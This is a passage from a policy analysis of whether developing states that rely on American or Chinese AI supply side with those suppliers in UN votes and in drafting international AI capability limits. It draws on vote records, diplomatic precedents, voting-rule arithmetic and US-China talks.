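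Specific threats helped, because governments knew what they had to do and what would happen if they didn't, but the threat over the court was the most specific and it failed with most members. The shipping threats combined specific penalties with an easy way to comply. Governments could vote for a delay without breaking a promise and explain the vote as a search for consensus, whereas signing an American agreement could breach a treaty.

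The powerful states could also see what each government did. This was unavoidable with the court agreements because they needed signatures. In the shipping vote, a small delegation could not have ignored an American threat without being noticed.

A narrow margin made pressure more worthwhile. The United States needed only a few dozen states to support or accept the delay, and moving four more votes than it needed would have been a comfortable win. But the earlier arithmetic suggests that a close vote also makes a client harder to sway, because its own vote is more likely to decide the result. Governments may not know how close a vote will be. Wright said that he and other American officials had heard the charge was certain to pass, and a government that believed this would have seen little point in risking its access to American ports to support it.

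How long a powerful state kept up economic pressure depended partly on how much the pressure hurt that state. Japan could afford fisheries aid for decades. The United States gave up its penalties over the court within about five years because they damaged its own military ties. In the shipping case, it got its postponement without banning any country's ships over the vote, so how much carrying out that threat would have hurt the United States was never tested.

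### How AI supply compares

No precedent closely matches a vote on AI. Japan, which paid for votes on whaling, was also one of the main states that the whaling limit restricted, as the United States and China would be under a training threshold. But whaling earned Japan little money and had no military value. The shipping limit was binding and would have imposed visible costs on American companies, while the AI resolutions so far bind nobody. None of the three cases involved two rival suppliers that might want the same vote.

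Cutting off AI supply is also a weaker threat than most of those in these cases. Many low-income states use so little AI that losing it would hurt them less than a port ban would hurt Liberia. A cut-off would also hurt an American company, whereas denying visas to a few diplomats does the United States almost no harm.

Supplies that a state is still waiting for may influence its vote more than supplies it already has, as Wang's finding that votes followed changes in aid suggests. A supplier could also ask a hesitant government to vote to send a proposed AI limit back for further study, which would let the government help without openly opposing the limit. Such a procedural vote might damage the limit as much as a defeat would.

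The shipping case makes the third premise, that suppliers use their leverage on risk positions, more plausible than it looked from the AI documents alone. An understaffed State Department might not follow every AI resolution, but several cabinet members were willing to call small countries about fuel standards once they saw they could win. The same administration rejects global governance of AI, so it might well apply similar pressure if a binding limit on American AI companies came close to adoption.

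But over the fuel rules, American officials threatened what would hurt most, which was access to American ports and territory, rather than supplies of fuel or ships. To defeat an AI limit, they could make the same kind of threat against a country that bought all its AI from China, or bought none. Dependence on American AI would then add only slightly to American leverage, so replacing American AI would do little to reduce it.

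## Do developing states side with their suppliers on AI so far?

Developing states have mostly not sided with the United States in UN votes on AI. The United States has repeatedly objected to AI texts since autumn 2025, and on most of them only a few developing states joined it in voting no. Siding with China is harder to detect, because China has usually supported what most developing states were asking for anyway.

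### The votes and signatures since 2024

In 2024 the two supplier states each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI and supported the other's, so developing states could support both without disappointing either supplier. The American resolution was the Assembly's first on AI. It linked safe and trustworthy AI to sustainable development and passed by consensus on 21 March, China News Service reported. China's followed in July. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* quotes the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, as saying that China proposed it because the gap in AI between developed and developing countries was widening.

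This agreement lasted until August 2025. On 26 August, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. By November the United States was voting against AI texts.

| Date | Text | Yes–no–abstain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe AI for development | No vote | Sponsored it |
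| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on the AI gap | No vote | Supported it |
| August 2025 | Creation of the UN panel and Global Dialogue | No vote | Let it pass |
| November 2025 | Military AI (First Committee) | 166–5–5 | Against |
| November 2025 | AI in nuclear command (First Committee) | 115–8–44 | Against |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117–2–2 | Against |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | 90 states and the EU endorsed it | Endorsed it |
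| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance (Second Committee) | 79–57–47 | Objected |

The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons also pass by wide margins. One was supported by 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The Geneva talks on the same weapons work by consensus, so there are no roll-call votes to compare.

The only binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, is little help in judging whether developing states side with their suppliers, because so few of them helped to write it. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), 11 states from outside the Council negotiated it. Five were Latin American, and none were from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia.

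### When Washington changed its vote

The military AI resolution provides a rough natural experiment. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted for a similar resolution in 2024 but against this one in November 2025. It warned the First Committee, which handles disarmament, about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". States that relied on American AI were about as dependent on it as a year earlier, so if they followed their supplier, many should have changed their votes too.

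Very few developing states can have sided with the United States on the resolution. Of the 176 states that voted, 166 supported it. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in opposing it, and five states abstained. North Korea and Russia were almost certainly not following Washington, so at most seven states could have been: Burundi, Israel and the five that abstained. Another 17 members cast no recorded vote. Burundi is one of the world's poorest countries and uses very little AI, so it is unlikely to have voted out of fear of losing American supply.

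The resolution on nuclear command had 44 abstentions, which makes it more plausible that some states were quietly pressured. But many American allies rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, and such states often abstain on disarmament texts that the United States opposes. Their abstentions would show dependence on American nuclear weapons rather than on American AI.

Argentina voted against the nuclear resolution when it reached the full Assembly in December, but it was not one of the five states that opposed the broader military AI text in committee. If Argentina had simply been copying American votes on AI, it would have opposed both.

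### The vote on the scientific panel

The February 2026 vote is the best test of American influence in the set. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 experts the Secretary-General had proposed for the panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Every client therefore knew what the United States wanted, and the vote concerned AI rather than nuclear weapons.

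Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, a reason unrelated to American AI. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, Newsday reported.

Partners in Pax Silica did not side with the United States. None of the other founding signatories voted no or abstained, and neither did any of the states that joined in June. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all large buyers of American AI, didn't either. Australia, Israel and South Korea, three of the founders, supported a European Union statement that welcomed the panel.

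Costa Rica and El Salvador went further by helping to run a UN process that the United States considered illegitimate. Costa Rica and Spain had guided the negotiations on the August resolution, and El Salvador was co-chairing the Global Dialogue with Estonia. Both countries still joined Pax Silica four months later, which suggests that the chance of retaliation over a vote like this one (q in the earlier decision rule) was low.

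Comparing buyers and non-buyers of American systems can't add much, because nearly every state uses American chips or cloud services somewhere, which leaves no proper group of non-buyers. Only one developing state voted no, so no statistical method could find a pattern in the opposition.

### The 72 states that cast no vote

The totals add up to 121 votes, so 72 of the Assembly's 193 members cast no recorded vote, 18 times as many as opposed or abstained. These absences need separate treatment because a state may have stayed away to avoid offending a supplier, or its small mission may have had another meeting to attend.

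In the February vote, 72 members cast no vote, 13 more than on a routine text unrelated to AI. The full Assembly voted on that text, about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, on the day it created the panel. The text passed by 114 votes to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations, so 59 members cast no vote. This is a fairer comparison than one with committee votes, which makes the February attendance look suspiciously low. Only ten members cast no vote on the Russian draft in committee in November 2026, but states attend committees heavily in autumn, when most resolutions come up.

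Some of the 72 may have had no right to vote. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote if it owes two full years of contributions. At the start of the February meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to fall below that limit.

American influence could still have affected who stayed away. Excluding the United States, 37.5% of members cast no vote. Pax Silica had 23 other member states by August 2026, not counting the EU itself, and at that rate about nine of them would have missed the vote. Chance alone would produce 14 or more absences only about 2% of the time, so a count that high would be worth investigating. This check needs the full roll call, because the UN's account of the meeting lists the opponents and abstainers but not the absentees.

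Argentina neither opposed the panel nor abstained, so it either voted for the panel or cast no vote. If it cast no vote, it would be the most interesting absentee, because it would have avoided a public disagreement with either Washington or the rest of the developing world.

### Paraguay and Argentina

Paraguay fits the dependence argument in some ways. It recognises Taiwan instead of the People's Republic of China, so it can't readily turn to Chinese state banks to finance a data centre. In 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested to senators that Paraguay's surplus electricity from the Itaipú dam could attract AI companies. A government waiting for such investment, with no obvious second supplier, might act on its supplier's wishes without being asked.

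Paraguay was also close to Washington on matters unrelated to AI. It signed an agreement with the United States on asylum seekers in August 2025 and one on the status of American troops that December. Other states that recognise Taiwan are in a similar position towards China, but none voted against the panel.

Paraguay's later record doesn't settle the question. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration along with the United States a week after the panel vote. In November 2026 it opposed the Russian draft, but so did Japan, Norway and Switzerland. A conservative government that liked the Trump administration but had no interest in American AI would have the same record.

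For Argentina, there is better evidence that it agreed with Washington before any supply arrangement. In autumn 2025 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee voted on a draft on "Information and communications technologies for sustainable development". The roll call shows that only Argentina and the United States voted against it and that Israel abstained. The United Arab Emirates, whose planned AI campus relies on American chips, voted in favour.

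Argentina joined Pax Silica more than half a year later. According to a United Nations transcript from the same session, its delegate rejected all paragraphs that did not match its foreign policy and argued that everything else the UN does is secondary to peace and security. The American representative made almost the same argument against the panel in February. Argentina's government seems to hold this view of the UN as doctrine, and applied it to consumer technology and trade as well as to AI.

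### The Russian draft of November 2026

The vote on Russia's AI draft was much closer than the others, at 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions. The United States opposed the draft, but so did the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan, so the close result is not clear evidence that developing states followed the United States. If every EU member followed Ireland, which spoke for the bloc, about 35 wealthy states spoke or voted against the draft. That leaves roughly 20 other opponents, including Paraguay.

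According to EconoTimes, the United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, Ireland objected that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Cuba supported the draft because it wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in making the rules. Mexico, which sends most of its exports to the United States, also voted in favour, though it asked the committee to respect the mandates of the panel and the Global Dialogue.

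Russia's sponsorship makes the result hard to interpret. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russian diplomats presented the draft as a call for wider access, with no monopoly for selected states or companies. A developing state could have agreed with the whole text and still abstained because of the war in Ukraine, or to stay on good terms with the EU, which now gives many poor countries more aid than Washington does.

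On the same occasion, the committee approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, with only Argentina, Israel and the United States against. So few states joined the United States in objecting when Europe did not, and many more did when Europe objected too. That pattern fits disputes over Russia and UN procedure better than fear of losing American AI. Some of the 47 abstentions could reflect that fear, but Zambia, the only developing country known to have explained its abstention, cited money for attending talks.

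### Why these votes reveal little about thresholds

None of these texts would have set a capability threshold. The panel declined to recommend policies in its first report. The two military resolutions call on governments to study risks and keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but they don't limit the capabilities of civilian models. A state could therefore support all of these texts and still oppose a rule requiring tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

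A second problem is that China supported several of the texts. A state that buys its chips from American companies and borrows from a Chinese bank sided with China against the United States when it voted for the panel. Its vote therefore doesn't show that it would oppose both suppliers if they agreed, as they might on a training threshold.

The United States also had little at stake. It could lose the February vote and ignore the panel, whereas the shipping charge would have cost American companies money. Cabinet members called small countries about shipping, but there is no sign that they did so about the panel's 40 experts. The lack of followers is therefore good evidence that clients don't automatically copy their supplier's AI votes, but weak evidence about what they would do under real pressure.

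The New Delhi declaration shows the kind of text that both suppliers will support. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the word "risk". Its section on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all endorsed the declaration, which was possible mainly because it places no obligations on them.

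The United States and China both signed the declaration, but some of their clients, including Argentina, Nigeria and South Africa, did not. Signing such a declaration is almost no evidence of a client's position on AI risk, and the reasons for not signing are also unclear. These three governments may have disliked the declaration, or they may not have sent anyone with the authority to endorse it.

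### Did developing states want access first anyway?

A simpler explanation for the voting record is that developing states want AI more than they want to restrain it. They supported the panel and the Global Dialogue because both offered them knowledge and a voice. They might be unenthusiastic about strict limits for the same reason, regardless of who sold them chips.

The consultations before the July 2026 Geneva dialogue offer some support, since governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. The consultations ran for six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments have to live with whatever their people can or can't do with AI, so the ranking is unsurprising. It is also limited evidence, because the dialogue can arrange training but can't restrain a company. A government could rank capacity-building first there and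 still want a binding limit elsewhere.

The bloc of developing states has held the same position throughout. In February, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote, and repeated the bloc's demand for "fair inclusion" in governing AI. China then urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". Here the developing states may be influencing their supplier. China wants the support of more than 100 of them, and adopting their main demand is an easy way to get it. A roll call in which they and China vote together would look the same whether China was following them or leading them.

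More delegations talked about AI than about climate change or human rights in the General Assembly's September 2026 general debate, Xinhua reported, and many presented it as a question of governance. Development came up again when the Assembly's president summed up the debate and called for governance that was attentive to developing countries' needs and would "prevent a new divide". Leaders also mentioned risks, so access is their first concern but not their only one.

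### What African governments say about safety

The most detailed evidence comes from Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and official statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 states and the Union. They rated how strongly each document emphasised development and how seriously it treated safety.

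All 14 strategies received the top rating for development, but their safety ratings varied widely. Nigeria and Morocco received high safety ratings, Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania received low ones, and the rest fell in between. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly well on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low.

The emphasis on development is the same everywhere, but safety ratings differ even among states with the same main supplier, at least in the few cases where the supplier is clear. Chinese companies run data centres in Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, yet Ghana's strategy is rated medium to high on safety and the other two are rated low. Nigeria, which has a Huawei network and a Chinese loan to pay for it, is rated highest. This suggests that suppliers may not be shaping these positions, though the sample is tiny and China may not care how an African strategy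 treats safety.

Iluobe and Selvan divide safety risks into two kinds. "Proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and lost jobs, are already visible. "Structural" risks include the concentration of power in a few companies and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. African governments that discuss safety mostly discuss proximate risks. They have reason to, since altered audio clips helped to inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election. A capability threshold mainly addresses structural risks, which hardly appear in the speeches and strategies.

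One possible reason is that governments treat safety as a luxury until people have clinics and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this account but raise two objections. First, several of the harms are already happening, so a poor government can't sensibly postpone dealing with them. Second, large technology companies help decide which problems count as priorities, so what looks like a government's own preference may partly come from those companies.

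The second objection is that dependence may still matter through persuasion, which votes can't detect. But Iluobe and Selvan rely on other research for this point, and the documents they studied don't show which company influenced which text. They also warn that strategies tend to promise more than governments can carry out, and acknowledge leaving out some speeches because of language barriers.

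The access-first explanation accounts for more of the record than supplier pressure does. Unlike supplier pressure, it explains why states with different suppliers are so uniformly enthusiastic about development, and why developing states backed the panel against American wishes. But the two can also work together. A government that badly wants AI and has no settled view on thresholds would give up little by voting as its supplier asked, much as landlocked states gave up little by voting with Japan on whales.

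### What domestic rules add

A UN vote has few direct consequences for a government, but a domestic AI law can bind the supplier's own companies. Laws and draft laws are therefore a second measure of how strict client governments want to be. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the rules of 20 "AI middle powers", defined as jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. They looked for duties to assess serious risks, test models, respect bans and report incidents, and recorded where a jurisdiction had none.

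Sixteen of the 20 governments had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were binding. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to test their models. Governments that set up bodies to evaluate models almost never gave those bodies the power to act on the results.

The finding most relevant to capability thresholds is that bans on what people do with AI systems were nearly four times as common as bans on what the systems can do. For example, a law might forbid using a chatbot to plan an attack without forbidding the release of a model that could help plan one. Few of these governments have therefore written anything resembling a domestic capability threshold, so it is hard to predict how they would vote on an international one.

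One ordinary explanation for this pattern is that a government has little power over a company with no headquarters, laboratories or taxable profits in its territory. Schwab and colleagues discuss the policy researcher Anton Leicht's view that such states should concentrate on how people use models because they can't realistically constrain the developers. On that view, weak duties on developers are a practical choice rather than a concession to Washington. Supplier pressure could also have produced the pattern, since American officials want markets that are easy to sell into, but the group includes rich countries such as Canada and France as well as developing ones, and the gap appears across the whole group outside the EU.

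Kenya and Nigeria do not fit the dependence argument well. Schwab and colleagues find that the two are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, while Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. All four governments are moving towards stricter rules, though their ties to the suppliers are quite different. Kenya has prospective American projects and a Huawei-built national data centre, Chile has joined Pax Silica, and Brazil has signed the agreement for China's WAICO.

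Draft bills also commit a government to little, though to more than speeches do. A government can publish a strict bill to please its voters and drop the strict parts before it becomes law. The survey describes the rules as they stood on 30 July 2026, so it can't show whether any clause disappeared after a supplier complained. Its 20 jurisdictions also aren't typical of developing states. Most of the states that would vote on a global limit have smaller markets and fewer lawyers, and many have written no rules for general-purpose AI.

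### A better test

The main weakness of all this evidence is that it compares states at one moment. A fairer test would measure how each state's position changed after it signed a supply deal, and compare that with the change over the same period in similar states that signed none (a difference-in-differences design).

Each vote gets a score: 1 if the state votes exactly as its supplier does, 0.5 if one of them abstains while the other votes yes or no, and 0 if they vote on opposite sides. The estimated effect is

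effect = (deal states after − deal states before) − (other states after − other states before).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average score of states with deals rises from 0.30 to 0.45, while the average for similar states without deals rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The effect of the deals would be 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. The rest of the rise would come from something else, such as a change in the questions or in the supplier's own position.

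Even this shift could reflect friendlier relations, since Washington may offer AI deals to governments that have recently moved closer to it, as Argentina's did after its 2023 election. Researchers could test this by repeating the calculation on votes unrelated to AI, such as the text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. If the states with deals also moved 0.04 closer to Washington on those votes, only 0.01 of the shift would be specific to AI. That would suggest a general change in foreign policy rather than leverage from supplying AI.

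The "before" period should also end before talks on a deal begin, because a government that hopes for a deal may try to please its supplier while it is still negotiating. Public positions from that period would be especially valuable, and Judith Kelley had a record of them for the International Criminal Court. Governments' written submissions to the Global Dialogue could serve as the same kind of baseline for AI, since they date from before the American export programme approved its first packages.

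The comparison would be more convincing if states became more exposed for reasons unrelated to their friendship with a supplier. The American chip rule of November 2026 comes close, because its stated reason was smuggling to China rather than how states had voted. If Indonesia, Malaysia and the other states that now need licences moved closer to American positions on AI over the next two years while neighbours such as Vietnam did not, dependence would be a plausible reason. The neighbours would be an imperfect comparison, however, because states with more smuggling may also have closer ties to China.

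Researchers would also need to decide how to treat absences. Counting them as abstentions would overstate pressure if small missions were just busy, but leaving them out would miss clients that stayed away from a vote, which is the easiest way to help a supplier. Researchers should calculate the effect both ways and distrust a result that appears under only one method. Because voting records don't show concessions made during drafting, they should also track amendments, explanations of vote and changes to domestic bills.

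The biggest obstacle to testing whether supply deals change states' positions is the small number of states. Suppose 20 states sign deals, and in any year 5% of states change their position on an AI limit for unrelated reasons. On average, one of the 20 would change its position for those reasons each year, and two or more would do so about 26% of the time. If the deals swayed two governments, a single vote would not be enough to distinguish that effect from chance. The test would need several years of votes, preferably on limits that both suppliers cared about.

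Until then, a close study of one country may be more informative. Kenya is a good candidate because its draft rules are demanding and its technology deal with Washington is still a proposal. If Kenya dropped the duties on AI providers from the bill soon after negotiations began, investigators could ask whether the two governments had discussed those duties in their meetings.

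## If votes followed suppliers, would wider participation still move the thresholds?

The fifth and last premise is that if clients vote with their suppliers, thresholds end up about where they would have been if the clients had no say. Whether that is true depends partly on voting arithmetic, because the same number of aligned votes can block any change to a limit in one forum and barely affect it in another.

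### An invented vote on a limit

The numbers in this example are invented. Eleven states, including the United States and China, are deciding how capable an AI model may be before a ban applies. On a scale from 0 to 10, where lower numbers are stricter, all eleven want 7. Then 80 developing states join, each of which would prefer 4.

Suppose a simple majority decides. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the options lie along a line and every voter prefers options closer to its own ideal, the median voter's ideal beats any alternative. With 91 states, the median is the 46th in order of strictness. If all 80 newcomers vote as they wish, the 46th state wants 4, so the limit drops from 7 to 4. If 35 of them, fewer than half, vote with their suppliers instead, 46 states back 7 and 45 back 4, so the limit stays at 7, as it would if no newcomers had joined.

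Many bodies require more than a simple majority to change a rule. If a change needs two-thirds of 91 members, or 61 votes, then 20 newcomers that vote with their suppliers are enough to keep the limit at 7, because the other 60 newcomers are one vote short. Under consensus, a single supplier can block any change by objecting.

Clients under pressure may prefer to abstain, and this makes the exact wording of the rule important.

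| Rule for moving the limit from 7 to 4 | Clients needed to stop it by voting no | Clients needed to stop it by abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | 35 | 69 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 20 | 59 |
| Two-thirds of all 91 members | 20 | 20 |
| Consensus | 0 | 0 |

A supplier needs 59 abstentions to stop a two-thirds majority if the rule counts only votes cast, but only 20 if it counts all members, because an abstention then has the same effect as a no vote. Drafters worried about pressure on small states could therefore make that pressure much less effective by counting only votes cast.

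Even 20 states is a lot, given that only one developing state voted with the United States against the UN's scientific panel in February 2026. But states would probably face much more pressure over a binding limit.

The limit jumps from 4 to 7 because all 80 newcomers want the same limit. Suppose instead that they split evenly among limits of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with 16 wanting each, and that the suppliers win over equal numbers from each group. Under majority rule, 20 aligned clients would then put the limit at 5, 30 would put it at 6, and it would take 35 to return it to 7. Clients may also give way only partly. If all 80 start at 4 and 35 of them move to 6 instead of 7, the limit ends up at 6. In both cases, dependence weakens the effect of wider participation without cancelling it.

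### If the suppliers want different limits

The example so far has assumed that the United States and China want the same limit. Suppose instead the United States wants 9, China wants 5 and the other nine original members still want 7. Of the 35 aligned clients, 18 follow the United States and 17 follow China. The remaining 45 newcomers vote for 4, and China and the 17 clients that follow it vote for 5, so the 46th state now wants 5.

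The 35 aligned votes no longer keep the limit at 7, because half of them now favour a stricter one. A proposal to move the limit from 7 to 5 would pass even under the two-thirds rule, with 63 votes.

If all 80 newcomers followed a supplier, 40 for each, the limit would return to 7. The newcomers' votes would cancel out, and the median would fall among the nine original members that followed neither supplier.

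Dependence could also tighten the threshold if a supplier wanted a stricter limit than its clients do. If China wanted 2 and 45 clients followed it, 46 states would vote for 2 and the limit would settle there, two points stricter than the clients would have chosen.

A country that leads in AI could gain from a limit that stopped others from catching up. The United States, for example, might support a ban on publishing the weights of very capable models, since its leading companies mostly sell access to closed ones. Client states that voted for such a ban to please Washington would be supporting a strict limit that threatened their own supply of free Chinese models.

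### Where the United States and China stand

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have officially proposed a global capability threshold in 2026. Their positions on catastrophic risk have changed during the year, but mostly in talks with each other and, for the United States, with AI companies.

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The White House pool reports quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) have "robust regulation" instead. The wording matters because a government that opposes only globalist regulation might accept a strict limit that it had written itself or negotiated with China, while one that opposes robust regulation would reject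 any strict limit. In both versions, Trump added that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management.

Those talks with China have become more specific. In May, Trump returned from Beijing saying that the two sides had discussed working together on "standard guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). The Next Web noted that the governments had not publicly agreed what the guardrails would cover. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews,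 *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), doesn't mention such an agreement. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times.

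The next day Trump made a larger claim, that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). No known text sets out such rules.

China is more open to international governance, but its position on limits is hardly more precise. IANS reported that Xi also called AI an engine of growth at the Shenzhen summit and urged wider use of it. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants disagreed about what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risk seriously. Some thought it would require evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Others thought recent American actions and model releases might already have started to change policymakers' minds.

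The US administration has begun to ask more of AI companies, though it still avoids binding rules. In September it announced an accord with the industry, when Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, including one for the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

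These are real signs of change, and there may be more. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided" factions in Trump's cabinet. But the changes so far do not bring the United States closer to accepting a limit that other countries vote on. In December 2025 it voted against a UN text on human control of nuclear command systems. Less than a year later, by Bessent's account, it accepted a broader principle about military AI in private talks with China. This suggests that the United States objects at least partly to the forum.

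*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that the two suppliers could agree on more. It compares 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. However, the documents were collected in April 2024, before Trump returned to office and rescinded the most important American one. Two governments can also share a worry, such as unreliable AI systems, and still disagree about where to set a limit.

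If the United States and China reached an agreement, their client states would have less protection from pressure. The agreement could also make those states' votes unnecessary, because the two governments could apply a training threshold to their own developers without asking anyone else. In May, Bessent described a similar approach for American rules alone, in which the United States would adopt its own best practices and then "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

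### Aligned votes and powerless forums

Wider participation could fail to move a threshold for two reasons. States that depend on American or Chinese AI may vote with their suppliers, or they may vote freely in a forum that has no power over the companies and governments that set thresholds.

In the invented example, suppose all 80 newcomers vote freely and the forum adopts a limit of 4. Developers are still working to 7. The change in what they actually do is

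change = p × (7 − v),

where v is the limit the forum adopts and p is the share of the gap that developers and their governments choose, or are forced, to close. If the forum can only make recommendations and everyone ignores them, p is 0 and so is the change, even though nobody put pressure on any voter. If the recommendation has a little influence and p is 10%, the limit in practice moves from 7 to 6.7.

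The table shows the limit developers would follow if the forum bound them fully and if it had no influence on them.

| | Forum binds developers | Forum has no influence |
|---|---|---|
| Clients vote freely | 4 | 7 |
| Enough clients vote with suppliers | 7 | 7 |

Three of the four results are 7, so we can't tell why a threshold didn't move just from the fact that it didn't. The possible reasons also call for different remedies. Cheaper alternatives to American and Chinese AI might let some states vote independently of their suppliers, but the threshold still wouldn't move if developers could ignore the forum. Giving the forum binding powers wouldn't help if enough of its members still voted with their suppliers.

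The nuclear ban treaty shows how little states can achieve by voting independently of the major powers. In July 2017, 122 states, mostly developing ones, voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, with one vote against and one abstention. All nine nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the talks. The treaty took effect in 2021, but none of the nine has joined it, so it has no legal force over their arsenals. The 122 states had defied every nuclear power, so dependence can hardly explain why the treaty changed so little.

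AI forums are in a similar position today, because the General Assembly can't bind those who set the main thresholds. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the Brookings discussion doubted the Assembly would achieve anything substantive on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. That doubt would apply whether or not clients voted freely.

The two obstacles are also connected. Suppliers have little reason to use their leverage on a forum that can't bind anyone. If governments gave such a forum binding power, its votes would become worth influencing, as the votes on shipping emissions were. In the table, the forum would move from the top right to the bottom left, and the threshold would stay at 7.

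### Setting the agenda

States can influence a limit before anyone votes on it. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that when voters can only accept a proposal or keep the existing rule, whoever writes the proposal can get a result far from what most voters want.

In the invented example, if a supplier writes the only proposal and sets the limit at 6, all 80 newcomers vote for it because 6 is closer to their preferred 4 than the existing 7 is. If a government that wants a limit of 2 writes the only proposal instead, they vote for that too, because 2 is also closer to 4 than 7 is. The two results differ by four points, although every newcomer votes freely in both cases. A place on the drafting committee can therefore affect the limit more than dozens of votes.

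Developing states have gained some influence of this kind. El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva dialogue in July 2026, and one of the dialogue's four themes was the gap in access to AI. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in the Brookings discussion saw the Geneva dialogue as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found the talks too abstract.

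Some leaders of developing states also meet AI companies directly. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency launched that month, brings together leaders of countries including Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are offline.

That is a worthwhile aim, but it has little to do with capability thresholds. The African Union's AI strategy also shows how a broader agenda can draw attention away from them. Okolo and Raji describe its four groups of risk, which cover the environment, AI systems themselves, wider social effects and African values. Electronic waste and data centres' water use are much more prominent in such a list than in most companies' safety policies. Developing states could therefore change what governments discuss without changing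 the threshold for dangerous biological capabilities. A two-day meeting with more subjects might even spend less time on that threshold.

### Supplying evidence

Wider participation may influence limits more through the evidence governments accept than through votes. The UN's scientific panel, which has a three-year mandate, draws members from all five UN regional groups. It doesn't recommend policies, but it can establish that a danger exists.

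According to participants in the Brookings discussion, Chinese AI law uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international AI safety reports. These reports are separate from the UN panel's work, though the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the series and now also co-chairs the panel. China may have adopted the categories because they were useful, whoever was on the panel. Their adoption is therefore evidence that scientific reports can influence a supplier's rules, but not that wider membership made the difference.

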